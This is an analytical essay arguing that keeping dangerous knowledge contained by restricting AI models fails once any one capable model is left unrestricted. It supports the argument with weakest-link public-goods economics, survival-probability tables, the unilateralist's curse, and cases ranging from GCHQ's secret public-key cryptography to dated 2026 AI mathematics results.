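# Containing dangerous knowledge by restricting AI models: the weakest-link problem

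## The argument and the terms it uses

Some knowledge, such as the design of a weapon or a way to break a widely used cipher, is dangerous because people can use it to do serious harm. *Containment* means keeping such knowledge from people who would use it that way. Governments and companies have mostly relied on secrecy. They classify reports, limit who may read them and punish anyone who passes them on. Secrecy can always fail because somebody else may work out the result, and AI models that can do original mathematics and science make this much more likely. Some people therefore propose restricting the models as well as the documents. But many models exist, held by many different people and organizations, and one capable model left unrestricted may be enough for containment to fail.

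### A secret that other people found

*Rederivation* means working out a result again from public knowledge and reasoning, without access to the withheld source. It happened long before AI, and cryptography has a well-documented case.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Banks and armies sent keys by courier. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* describes dispatch riders with padlocked briefcases and the American government transporting keys by the ton. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that secure communication needed a shared secret, so nobody had a reason to look for an alternative. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report suggesting that the recipient of a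 call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. Because the recipient takes part in the scrambling, no key from the sender is needed.

Ellis wondered whether ordinary encipherment could work the same way, and within a few minutes proved that in theory it could. The method in his classified report of January 1970 required look-up tables far too large to build. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encipher a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decipher it. Malcolm Williamson devised a different scheme in January 1974 and a simpler one later. Singh reports that Cocks and Williamson each needed less than an hour to devise a scheme after hearing Ellis's idea.

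GCHQ kept all of this secret. In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, publicly proposed the same idea, and in November they published a working method. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described theirs in April 1977. Ellis writes that Diffie and Hellman's method was Williamson's simpler scheme with one extra condition on a number. Cocks's method is a special case of the MIT method, now known as RSA.

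Nothing suggests that GCHQ's work leaked. According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made a parallel invention. In *Front doors and strong locks*, Hannigan (2016), a later director of the agency, described the secret work as "mirrored independently on the outside". Independent invention is more likely, because banks and companies faced the same cost of moving keys around that had led Ellis to the problem, and the mathematics was in the textbooks.

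The agencies misjudged how close outsiders were to discovering the technique. In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work; they managed it about a month later. *Non-Secret Encryption*, by Bomgardner, recounts that by October an official at the American National Security Agency (NSA) had concluded in a memorandum that the technique was no longer secret. GCHQ nevertheless kept its own papers secret until 1997. When Diffie took Ellis to a pub in 1982 and asked how he had invented the technique, Ellis told him nothing, and reported afterwards that people like Diffie "have no magic powers to get information unless we give it". Ellis's files were still secret, but Diffie had published the result six years earlier.

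Secrecy about a source protects a result only while nobody else can derive it. GCHQ's secrecy contained Cocks's result for roughly three years, from his report to the open publications, and how long it lasted depended on people outside the agency. GCHQ kept its work secret for more than two decades after that, though the result was already public.

The case is a poor guide to how much damage an escaped result does. Public-key cryptography now secures banking and shopping on the internet. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, worried in 1979 that its spread would erode the agency's technical advantage, and governments later tried and failed to limit strong encryption with export controls. Yet Bomgardner concludes that the NSA went on doing its job. Schneier adds in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ had the mathematics but never grasped what it was for. An agency that had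 understood its discovery might have guarded it differently, but it's hard to see how that would have stopped anyone at Stanford.

A more recent attempt at secrecy ended much faster. In March 2026 Google announced that a future quantum computer could break a common form of encryption, which protects Bitcoin among other things, with far fewer resources than experts had thought. It withheld the quantum circuits (the exact sequences of operations) and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets outsiders check a claim without seeing the details behind it. Babbush and Neven (2026) explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google did this so outsiders could verify the weakness without learning how to exploit it.

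The secret lasted 63 days, until André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, built circuits that needed about 1% more qubits than Google's most compact design and about 11% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, quotes the post-mortem by Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits. Google's team had already published the central technique the previous October, so a rival only had to "read over our prior papers and put two and two together". Gidney also thought the announcement itself had helped, because knowing that a problem has a solution can remove the hardest part of solving it. This fits the GCHQ story rather well, since nobody looked for a solution while the problem seemed impossible, and after Ellis showed that it could be solved, two newcomers each solved it in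 less than an hour.

### Why attention moves from documents to models

Diffie, Hellman and Schrottenloher are unusual people. For most of history, a secret could last a long time because few outsiders had the skill and interest to rederive it. AI models loosen that limit, because a model that can do the reasoning makes it available to anyone who can use the model, and one model can work on many problems at once.

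A clear example, on a harmless subject, occurred in late October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a long-standing conjecture that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs a running time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted it with an algorithm that an internal research version of its Claude model had discovered. A model at OpenAI refuted it independently at the same time, as Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* for the Russian science site N + 1. If either company had withheld its proof, the other's would still have come out that week. Both are leading laboratories, though, so the episode is evidence about rederivation between rivals at the frontier, but only weak evidence about what a person at home could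 do.

AI models are also producing results that bear on security. Anthropic reports that Claude, which had earlier found programming errors in encryption software, can now find mathematical flaws in the encryption algorithms themselves. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that in August 2026 the company WarpSpeed presented an AI-designed circuit that performs the same code-breaking task as Google's with substantially fewer computing resources. Schrottenloher's circuits were already public, so WarpSpeed could have built on them.

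Restricting access to a document does not stop a model that can work out the contents without it. The law faces the same difficulty. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a student derives it alone. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work. Zhang and Henderson expect the same rule to extend to AI models, and want official safety evaluations to cover systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research. But such a rule applies to people who communicate the result, and leaves the ability to derive it intact.

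The remaining option is to control the model that derives the knowledge. People inside the laboratories already talk about models the way officials once talked about files. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report that employees consider some models too powerful ever to release. Their worry extends beyond dangerous knowledge to a growing gap between the models' power and people's control over them.

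### What it means to restrict a model

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, which determine what the model produces in response to a given input. During *training*, computers run the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. *Inference* is running the finished model to get an answer. Training a leading model takes a data centre and a great deal of money, while a single answer costs very little and copying the file costs next to nothing.

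Containment depends most on who holds the weights. A *hosted* model runs on the computers of its developer or a partner. Users send it questions and receive answers over a network, but never have the weights. The developer of an *open-weight* model has published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

A *restricted* model is one that will not give its users the dangerous result, because it refuses, because someone monitors what they ask, or because the developer limits who may use it. These restrictions are far easier to apply to a hosted model, where every question passes through the developer's computers. Zhang and Henderson point out that a developer can filter a closed model's outputs, but that filtering is extremely difficult once the weights are public, and that nobody can take back a release.

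Last, a *sufficiently capable* model is one that can rederive a given result with the tools and computing power its user has. The term is relative to the result. A model may be capable enough to find a flaw in a piece of software but not to design a new cipher, and the same model may succeed on a rented cluster but fail on a laptop.

### The argument

With these terms, the case against relying on restricted models takes four premises and two conclusions.

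1. One derivation that escapes ends containment.
2. Any sufficiently capable unrestricted model can supply that derivation.

*So containment holds only while every sufficiently capable model is restricted.*

3. The set of sufficiently capable models grows, and it includes open-weight models and models built in other countries.
4. No enforcement can cover them all indefinitely.

*So containment through restricted models cannot be permanent.*

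Premise 1 says "escapes" because knowledge can still be contained after someone derives it. The government made it illegal to distribute the weapon design Phillips derived, and GCHQ kept Cocks's method in a safe. Containment ends when a derivation reaches people who will use it to do harm, or people who will spread it until it reaches someone who will. After that, no one can contain it again.

According to Premise 2, an unrestricted model *can* supply the derivation, but it will do so only if somebody asks. The step to the first conclusion therefore assumes that someone with access to the model will eventually ask for the result and then misuse it or pass it on. That assumption could easily be false for a hosted model with a dozen vetted users, but it is much harder to doubt for a model that anyone in the world can download.

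Reasoning alone also cannot produce every result. A theorem, an algorithm or a flaw in a program can be derived from information already available, and a computer can often check the answer, as it could with Schrottenloher's circuits. Other results, such as how a particular altered microbe behaves, depend on facts that nobody has measured yet, so they require experiments. If the only laboratory data are in the withheld source, guarding that source still helps contain the knowledge. The argument is strongest where reasoning is enough, and it weakens as more of the work requires experiments.

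For a given dangerous result, let S(t) be the set of models that can derive it at time t, and R(t) the set of models under restriction. The first conclusion is conditional. Containing the result until some date T requires that S(t) ⊆ R(t) at every moment t up to T, meaning that every capable model is also restricted throughout that period, because a late restriction cannot recall a result that is already out. This conclusion doesn't predict whether the condition will hold. The second conclusion, the pessimistic one, is a prediction that at some point S(t) will include a model outside R(t). It also relies on premises 3 and 4, which are empirical and political.

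A reader can accept the conditional claim and reject the pessimistic one. Someone who thinks that only a few companies will ever be able to build the relevant models, and that governments can keep track of the chips those companies need, has grounds to reject premise 4. The conditional claim then gives that person a reason to want a *universal restriction*, covering every sufficiently capable model, whoever holds it. Someone who accepts both claims will probably put more effort into defences that still work after the result is out. Zhang and Henderson lean this way, suggesting that governance might focus on "downstream interventions" more than on limits to information. Phillips also leaned this way, and drew his bomb to show that the government should guard its plutonium better.

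## Why one unrestricted model can be enough

Under Premise 1, one escaped derivation ends containment, so many parties must provide containment together and any one of them can destroy it. Economists have studied shared benefits like this since the early 1980s, mostly in the context of dikes, alliances and computer networks. Their work helps show when the premise holds and how the parties will probably behave.

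### Three rules for a shared good

Economists call a benefit a *public good* when everyone can enjoy it, including people who did nothing to provide it. They used to assume that the amount everyone gets is the sum of what each party contributes. In 1983 the UCLA economist Jack Hirshleifer added two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and under the *best-shot* rule the largest one does.

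Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each landowner builds a dike along his own stretch of shore, as high as he likes, and the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Someone who builds a three-metre dike next to a neighbour's one-metre dike has one metre of protection. If the islanders instead all carried earth to a single bank, only the total would matter. If each of them raised a refuge mound, only the tallest would matter, because everybody could run to it. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* makes the same comparison with a city whose safety may depend on the total work put into one wall, on that wall's lowest point, or on the highest of several walls.

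Let x_i be party i's contribution and X the level that everyone gets. The sum rule is X = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n. The weakest-link rule is X = min(x_i) (Hirshleifer 1985, *From weakest-link to best-shot*), and the best-shot rule is X = max(x_i).

### From discovery to containment

Discovery follows the maximum rule. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give research as an example of a best-shot good, because the greatest effort achieves the breakthrough for everyone and makes the other efforts redundant. This is welcome when the breakthrough is a vaccine, but if the result is dangerous, once one laboratory releases it, it makes no difference that the others failed to find it or kept it secret.

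Let d_i be 1 if a derivation escapes from holder i and 0 if none does. The result is out when max(d_i) = 1. Containment holds when every d_i is 0, so

containment = 1 − max(d_i) = min(1 − d_i).

Containment is therefore a weakest-link good whenever discovery is a best-shot good. It lasts only until a derivation gets out from any one holder. Containment of public-key cryptography ended when it got out from Stanford, which happened before it got out from GCHQ.

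Not all of AI safety is a weakest-link problem. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies each of the three rules to a different part of the field. It treats shared safety standards as depending on combined effort, and technical breakthroughs in safety as a best-shot good. It applies the weakest-link rule to basic safeguards and monitoring, because unsafe development in any one place could create risks for everybody, much as a disease can arise in one country and spread to others.

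The step from maximum to minimum also depends on three conditions. First, one derivation has to be enough. This is true of an algorithm or a flaw in a program, since deriving the same thing twice adds nothing, but not of an attack that needs several steps to succeed. Second, copying has to take almost no effort, so that what one holder lets out can reach everybody. A page of mathematics meets this condition, but a laboratory procedure that works only for someone with years of practice may not, because the text doesn't convey the skill. Third, a published result has to be impossible to withdraw, since otherwise the holders could restore containment after a leak.

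In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out that the dike example also has a gap. Brooks divides a square island between a nervous landowner in the west and a more relaxed one in the east. On the usual account, the nervous one builds only as high as his neighbour, since anything higher is wasted, and builds nothing if his neighbour builds nothing. But he could also run a dike along the border, which would keep him dry whatever his neighbour did. He would then have to build the length of three sides of the island instead of two. This is wasteful if the neighbour wants protection too, because between them they build five sides where a joint dike needs four.

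No country can keep a published result from hostile readers, because they can get it wherever they are. But a country can sometimes make the result useless against itself by repairing the vulnerable software or replacing the broken cipher. The least careful holder then still determines whether the result stays secret, but no longer determines how safe everyone is. When no such repair exists, the original island example fits better, because everyone's safety still depends on the least careful holder.

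### The odds over ten years and over a hundred

Nobody knows beforehand which holder will leak, so a forecast has to use probabilities. Suppose that n holders each have a capable model, and that in any given year each of them lets a derivation escape with probability p, independently of the others and of what happened in earlier years. One holder gets through one year with probability 1 − p. All n holders get through T years with probability

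(1 − p)^(nT).

If the holders' risks differ, the chance of survival is the product of (1 − p_i)^T over all holders. The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Holders and their yearly risk | Years | Chance that containment survives |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 20% | 10 | about 10% |
| Nine perfect, one at 20% | 10 | about 11% |
| Nine at 0.1%, one at 10% | 10 | about 32% |
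| Ten at 0.1% | 10 | about 90% |
| Ten at 0.1% | 100 | about 37% |
| A hundred at 0.1% | 10 | about 37% |

In the first case, nine holders are very careful and one is not, so containment will probably fail. Making the nine perfect would raise the chance that containment holds by about one percentage point. Bringing the tenth up to their standard would raise it from about 10% to about 90%.

Effort spent on the careful holders does some good, because cutting the yearly risk by a given number of percentage points helps almost equally whichever holder the cut comes from. But the nine careful holders have only 0.9 percentage points of yearly risk between them, so removing all of it does about as much good as cutting the tenth holder's risk from 20% to 19.1%. The tenth holder matters so much because it accounts for nearly all the risk that could be removed.

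The last two rows have no conspicuous weak link. Ten holders, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk of a leak a year, have only about a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a century, though that level of risk would be impressive for any organization. A hundred such holders have the same chance over a decade, because at a given level of risk the chance depends only on the product nT. It falls to 50% after about 690 holder-years, which is 69 years for ten holders and about seven for a hundred. Under Premise 3 the number of holders grows, so the time available shrinks even if nobody becomes less careful.

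With any constant risk above zero, the chance that containment survives goes to zero as T increases. For containment to have a chance of lasting forever, the annual risk must fall fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite. If the ten holders' combined risk started at 1% a year and shrank by a tenth every year, containment would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever. Such a decline is mathematically possible, but it's hard to see what would produce it while more and more parties are acquiring capable models.

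Independence is the most doubtful assumption, since one trick for getting round refusals might work on several models at once. If the holders tend to fail together, containment survives more often than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where ten holders with a 0.1% yearly risk all fail together or not at all, they are as safe as a single holder and have a 99% chance of getting through ten years. But correlation can't make containment likely in the first row, because the group can't be more likely to survive than its riskiest member, and a holder with a 20% yearly risk has only an 11% chance of lasting ten years.

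Seen in advance, containment depends slightly less on its weakest link than a chain does. Arce and Sandler use the term *weaker-link* for goods where the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help a little. Their examples include pest control, virus protection on a computer network and the enforcement of treaties against smuggling. Hirshleifer's formula covers the range between the sum and the minimum by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. If all the weights are one, the result is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has weight one and the rest have zero, the result is the weakest link.

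The survival formula falls in this middle range. Let s_i be holder i's chance of getting through the whole period without leaking. A small increase in s_i raises the product of all the chances by that increase times the product of the other holders' chances, so the same increase helps most where s_i is lowest. If one holder is certain to leak, its s_i is zero, and the product is zero however careful the others are. An open-weight model that anyone can question about the dangerous result is probably close to that case.

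### How the parties can be expected to behave

So far the risks have been fixed numbers. In practice each holder decides how careful to be, partly by looking at the others.

In Varian's model, each party gains a value v_i if the shared system works and bears a cost c_i for each unit of effort. Under the weakest-link rule, no party has a reason to exceed the lowest effort among the others, because extra effort would add no protection. Each party also stops where a little more safety is no longer worth its cost to them. The result is a range of *Nash equilibria*, situations in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. These include every common level of effort from zero up to a ceiling, which is set by the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost.

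For AI models, it can be stable for all governments to be strict or for all to be lax. A government that expects a rival to leave a capable model open gains little by restricting its own, and the rival may be reasoning the same way. Governments may also value containment differently. One that doubts the danger, or earns a lot from unrestricted models, will stop at a low level of restriction. Governments that care more can then do no better than match that level, as long as containment depends only on the least restrictive government and nobody pays that government to do more.

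Varian also finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as parties join, if some parties find effort more burdensome than others. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds care very burdensome. If the parties are identical, their number doesn't affect reliability in Varian's model. In the survival formula, however, every extra holder adds another chance of an accident, even if all of them are equally careful. AI developers differ a great deal and can have accidents, so both effects probably apply.

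Strict liability makes whoever causes a leak pay for the damage. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule it generally fails to produce the right amount of effort, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful and can then become the weakest link itself. A negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard of care, and a party pays only if it fell short. The standard also gives everyone a level of effort to aim at, which helps when many levels are stable. But a negligence rule requires a court with authority over every holder, and no such court exists for models in different countries.

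Hirshleifer was more hopeful than this account might suggest. Under the weakest-link rule nobody can free ride, because a party that cuts its own contribution also cuts its own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) tested this in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Subjects contributed to a shared good under each of the three rules, either one after another or through simultaneous sealed bids. Theory predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The sequential games strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules, but with sealed bids the subjects made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

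Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) review the later experiments in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* and report that cooperation holds up between two players and fairly well among three. Unfortunately, contributions usually fall quickly to the minimum in larger groups, although there are exceptions.

The game they use shows why. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and receives

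0.6 + 0.2m − 0.1k,

where k is the player's own number and m is the lowest number anyone picks. If everyone picks 7, each gets 1.3, and if everyone picks 1, each gets 0.7. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 gets only 0.1.

Suppose a player thinks that each of the others will pick either 7 or 1. By the formula, picking 7 is worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all of the others pick 7. With one other player, that requires 50% confidence that they will pick 7. With three others, it requires 79% confidence in each, and with nine, 93%. Even if all the players want the best outcome and know that the others want it too, a little doubt about each person is enough to make caution the better choice.

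In Varian's theory, moving in turn helps because the first party knows that the others will match it, so only the best equilibrium remains. Cartwright and colleagues tested a version of this with groups of four, in which one player chose publicly before the other three. In some groups the leader picked a high number and the rest followed, but in most the outcome stayed poor despite the leaders' efforts. Leaders who volunteered did no better than those chosen at random. In an earlier experiment they describe, a leader read out a speech urging everyone to coordinate, which worked in groups of two but failed in groups of ten.

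Experiments in which students choose numbers are a rough guide to how governments would behave, since governments can negotiate for years and inspect one another. Cartwright and colleagues also list features that helped in other experiments, such as letting players talk beforehand or opt in to the game. Still, Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, conclude that the experimental evidence doesn't support Hirshleifer's suggestion that groups will settle on the best of the available equilibria. The experiments also make coordination easier in one way, because all the players have the same payoffs, while a developer that sells open-weight models and a government that fears them have different ones.

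Cornes and Hartley prove that a broad family of weaker-link goods has only one equilibrium, so nobody has to guess which of many the others expect. That equilibrium may still be poor, and it doesn't generally approach the best outcome as the good comes closer to a strict weakest link. Free riding can also return. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, the party that makes the first unit of effort gives up 2 to do so, and both parties receive a benefit of 3. A matching unit from the other party would add only 1. One party therefore does the work alone, though both would be better off if each contributed two units. Similarly, if one country's restrictions do some good by themselves, its allies may choose not to impose their own.

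### Leaks by people who mean well

Holders may leak a result through carelessness or because restriction is too great a burden on them. Some will also leak it because they believe it should be public.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group in which everyone wants what is best for all and any one member can act alone. Each member estimates the value of an action, such as publishing a discovery, and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors. Suppose the true value is negative and each member has a probability p of wrongly judging it positive. With N members, the probability that at least one of them acts is

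1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is one minus the survival formula for a single year, with errors of judgement in place of leaks. Bostrom and colleagues call the effect the *unilateralist's curse*. In their example, the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single member then publishes by mistake about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four members does so is about 50%. This can happen even though nobody in the group is selfish or careless and the average opinion may be right, because the most optimistic member decides whether the group's information is published.

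Weakest-link theory attributes the failure to differences in costs and interests, and its remedies are payments, penalties and reassurance. These do little to prevent honest mistakes. To reduce such mistakes, Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people who share such a decision talk to each other first and become less willing to act alone. They calculate how much evidence a member should demand before acting. With four members, and assuming the action is equally likely to be good or bad before anyone evaluates it, the best threshold is an estimated value of about 1 instead of 0. If all four use this threshold in the example above, the chance of wrongful publication falls from about 50% to about 9%. If one of them ignores it, the chance is about 21%, so this kind of caution also depends a good deal on the least cautious person.

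*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw of collective action in general, when those who know they can be wrong will already act with caution. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. Many people who acted alone benefited the world. Both replies concern whether acting alone is wise or harmful, but containment fails when someone publishes a dangerous result, even if that person's record is otherwise excellent.

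Bostrom and colleagues note that the mathematics of the curse is the same when any one party can spoil something that needs everyone, as when a treaty takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it. A universal restriction also needs everyone, so a single government that honestly believes restriction does more harm than good can prevent it, even if every other government has judged the matter correctly.

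### Hard cases

A state may derive a dangerous result and tell nobody. GCHQ did this, and Bostrom and colleagues describe a case with a far more dangerous secret. Only four governments are thought to have known how the hydrogen bomb works until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. This is consistent with Premise 1, because nothing had escaped. In the survival formula, such a state counts as a holder with a low yearly risk, because a government gains little by publishing the design of a weapon its rivals lack. If the state would use the result to do harm, containment has already failed.

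The formula is hard to apply in practice because n must include everyone able to derive the result, and nobody has a list of those people. In the case of the hydrogen bomb, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the secret mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy. An observer who set n at four, for the four governments, would have left out the magazine.

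The yearly risk can also change suddenly. Bostrom and colleagues recount that in 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion, and decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues about his idea, which started the British bomb project. A forecast based on his conduct before the war would have been badly wrong.

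The minimum rule is too strict for harms that grow with the number of people who use a result. Suppose that 1,000 people would use a new method of fraud if the model they already had explained it, but only 50 would bother to find an unrestricted one. Restricting the popular models would then prevent 95% of the fraud, even though containment in the strict sense would have failed. Protection in this case is closer to a sum, because each restricted model prevents some of the harm. If one user can cause a catastrophe, going from 1,000 potential users to 50 still lowers the odds, but it leaves 50 people who could do it. How much the odds fall depends on whether those 50 are the most determined of the 1,000, which seems likely because they went looking. The same distinction matters for rules that judge a model by the danger it adds to what is already available. An extra source may add very little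 to the risk of a catastrophe that one user could cause anyway, but quite a lot to a harm that grows as access gets easier.

The last case is a weak link with only harmless users, such as an unrestricted model that a university runs for a dozen mathematicians. Its yearly risk could be very small, but the mathematicians would also have to recognize a dangerous result and keep it to themselves. Diffie, Hellman and Schrottenloher were harmless by ordinary standards, and they published what they found, as researchers normally do.

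Containment gets harder as the number of users grows. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance per year of letting the result out, the yearly risk is about one in 83,000 with a dozen users and 63% with a million. About 220,000 users this trustworthy would be enough to give a model the same 20% yearly risk as the weak link in the worked example.

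## Which models are capable enough to matter

Premise 2, that any sufficiently capable unrestricted model can supply the derivation, is almost true by definition, because "sufficiently capable" means able to rederive the result. It is uncertain how many models meet that definition and whether anyone can identify them in time. If three hosted models qualify, their developers could perhaps contain a result together, but containment probably won't last long if a few hundred do. Whether a model qualifies also depends on the user's tools and computing power, so nobody can tell by examining the model alone.

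### The same model can fail and then succeed

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas and none of them worked, so a tester who stopped there would have recorded a failure. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of a model that each work on part of the task. Anthropic reports that this second attempt went much deeper and led to a new lower bound, which is a lesser result than the hypothesis itself but still original mathematics.

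Repeated attempts alone can bring a model over the threshold. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. The same formula applies to the unilateralist's curse.

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. But repetition helps only if the user can pick out the right answer. Mathematicians can do this with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Someone without a laboratory can't tell which of 300 conflicting predictions about a microbe's behavior is right.

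Tools such as Lean therefore change what a model can do for its user, and so does further training. Anyone who has a model's weights can keep training it on a single subject at a small fraction of the original cost. What a model can do also depends on what has been published. A model that can't reach a result in January may reach it in June, after somebody has published half of the argument.

S(t), the set of models that can derive a result at time t, can therefore grow even if nobody releases a new model. A model that was too weak when it was released can join the set two years later because its users have better software, cheaper chips or more published work to draw on. The developer of a hosted model can retest it every few months and tighten the restrictions. The developer of an open-weight model can also retest it, but can't enforce new restrictions on copies that people have already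 downloaded.

### Two laboratories, the same results

Twice in the autumn of 2026, models from separate developers reached the same new result, which is evidence that more than one model is capable enough to matter.

The first case was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to solve 3-SAT. That problem asks whether a set of variables can be made true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. OpenAI announced on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic released its own refutation later. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 28 October, already pointed readers to simpler proofs by two other researchers.

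There is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic made their discoveries independently. OpenAI published first, so its model can't have used Anthropic's paper. In that paper, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic dates the discovery of its core algorithm to 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, and describes the two discoveries as made "independently and concurrently". Anthropic's model needed 14 million output tokens (words or parts of words) and no human input. However, the date is Anthropic's own account, and rumours do pass between laboratories.

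The second case concerned two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The formula for the determinant adds some products of entries and subtracts others, while the formula for the permanent adds them all. There are fast methods for the determinant. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any polynomial in the number of rows. Theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that it is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field, though it doesn't settle that problem.

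On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that computing the permanent needs at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations. Later that day, OpenAI released a proof of a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds, which Scott Aaronson (2026) gives in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, exceed every polynomial.

It is harder to establish here what each laboratory knew. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that the releases came 3 hours and 47 minutes apart and that OpenAI's included 440,000 lines of Lean. To write that much after seeing Anthropic's paper, OpenAI would have needed to produce more than 1,900 lines a minute, so it very probably had its proof already. OpenAI's weaker bound also suggests this, since a copyist would presumably have copied the better one. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some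 ideas but differ at key steps. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho), a short item on a Czech computing site, describes them as independently developed. None of this shows whether people at either company had heard that the other was close, and such a hint can be valuable, as Gidney observed about Google's quantum circuits.

Two groups that publish on the same day may have been in contact, so their results may not be independent discoveries. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, only hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster's statement also described his interactions with OpenAI.

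For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, at least, the dates show that one laboratory could not have contained the result by keeping it secret. Anthropic did keep its algorithm to itself for those ten days, presumably to check it and write it up. Even if it had meant to keep the algorithm secret permanently, the secret would have lasted only until 26 October. Secrecy would probably have failed for VP ≠ VNP too, since withholding Anthropic's proof would have delayed the result by about four hours.

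### How far the evidence reaches

Both results are pure mathematics, which needs no laboratory, so they are evidence only about secrets that can be discovered by reasoning alone. Code-breaking is the most obvious dangerous subject of that kind. In *Every call* (2026), a satirical dialogue with a financial journalist, Aaronson describes having specific information that AI laboratories will soon release a major theoretical advance in code-breaking that doesn't endanger any system now in use. Aaronson had heard only rumours of more dangerous discoveries, but took them seriously because earlier rumours about mathematical breakthroughs had proved correct.

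A new theorem can also be useless in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT just tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. An attacker would gain nothing from it. Finding a method that works on real systems may be harder than finding one that works in principle, or may just be different, and we can't tell which from the October results.

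The models were also among the strongest in existence, and both companies kept them for internal use. This is still a serious limit, though less of one than it was. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. Researchers had spent decades looking for an algorithm this fast. According to Aaronson, the three credit the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI offers to the public. People outside the laboratories can therefore now get original results from a model they don't control, though these three are experts who checked and simplified the argument, so the case doesn't show what an amateur could do.

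Both laboratories tried these problems because they are famous, so the matches may be less typical than they look. Only one laboratory, or neither, might look for an obscure dangerous result. Nobody has published a comparison of two laboratories' models on the same long list of open problems, so it isn't known how often one model could find a result that another has found.

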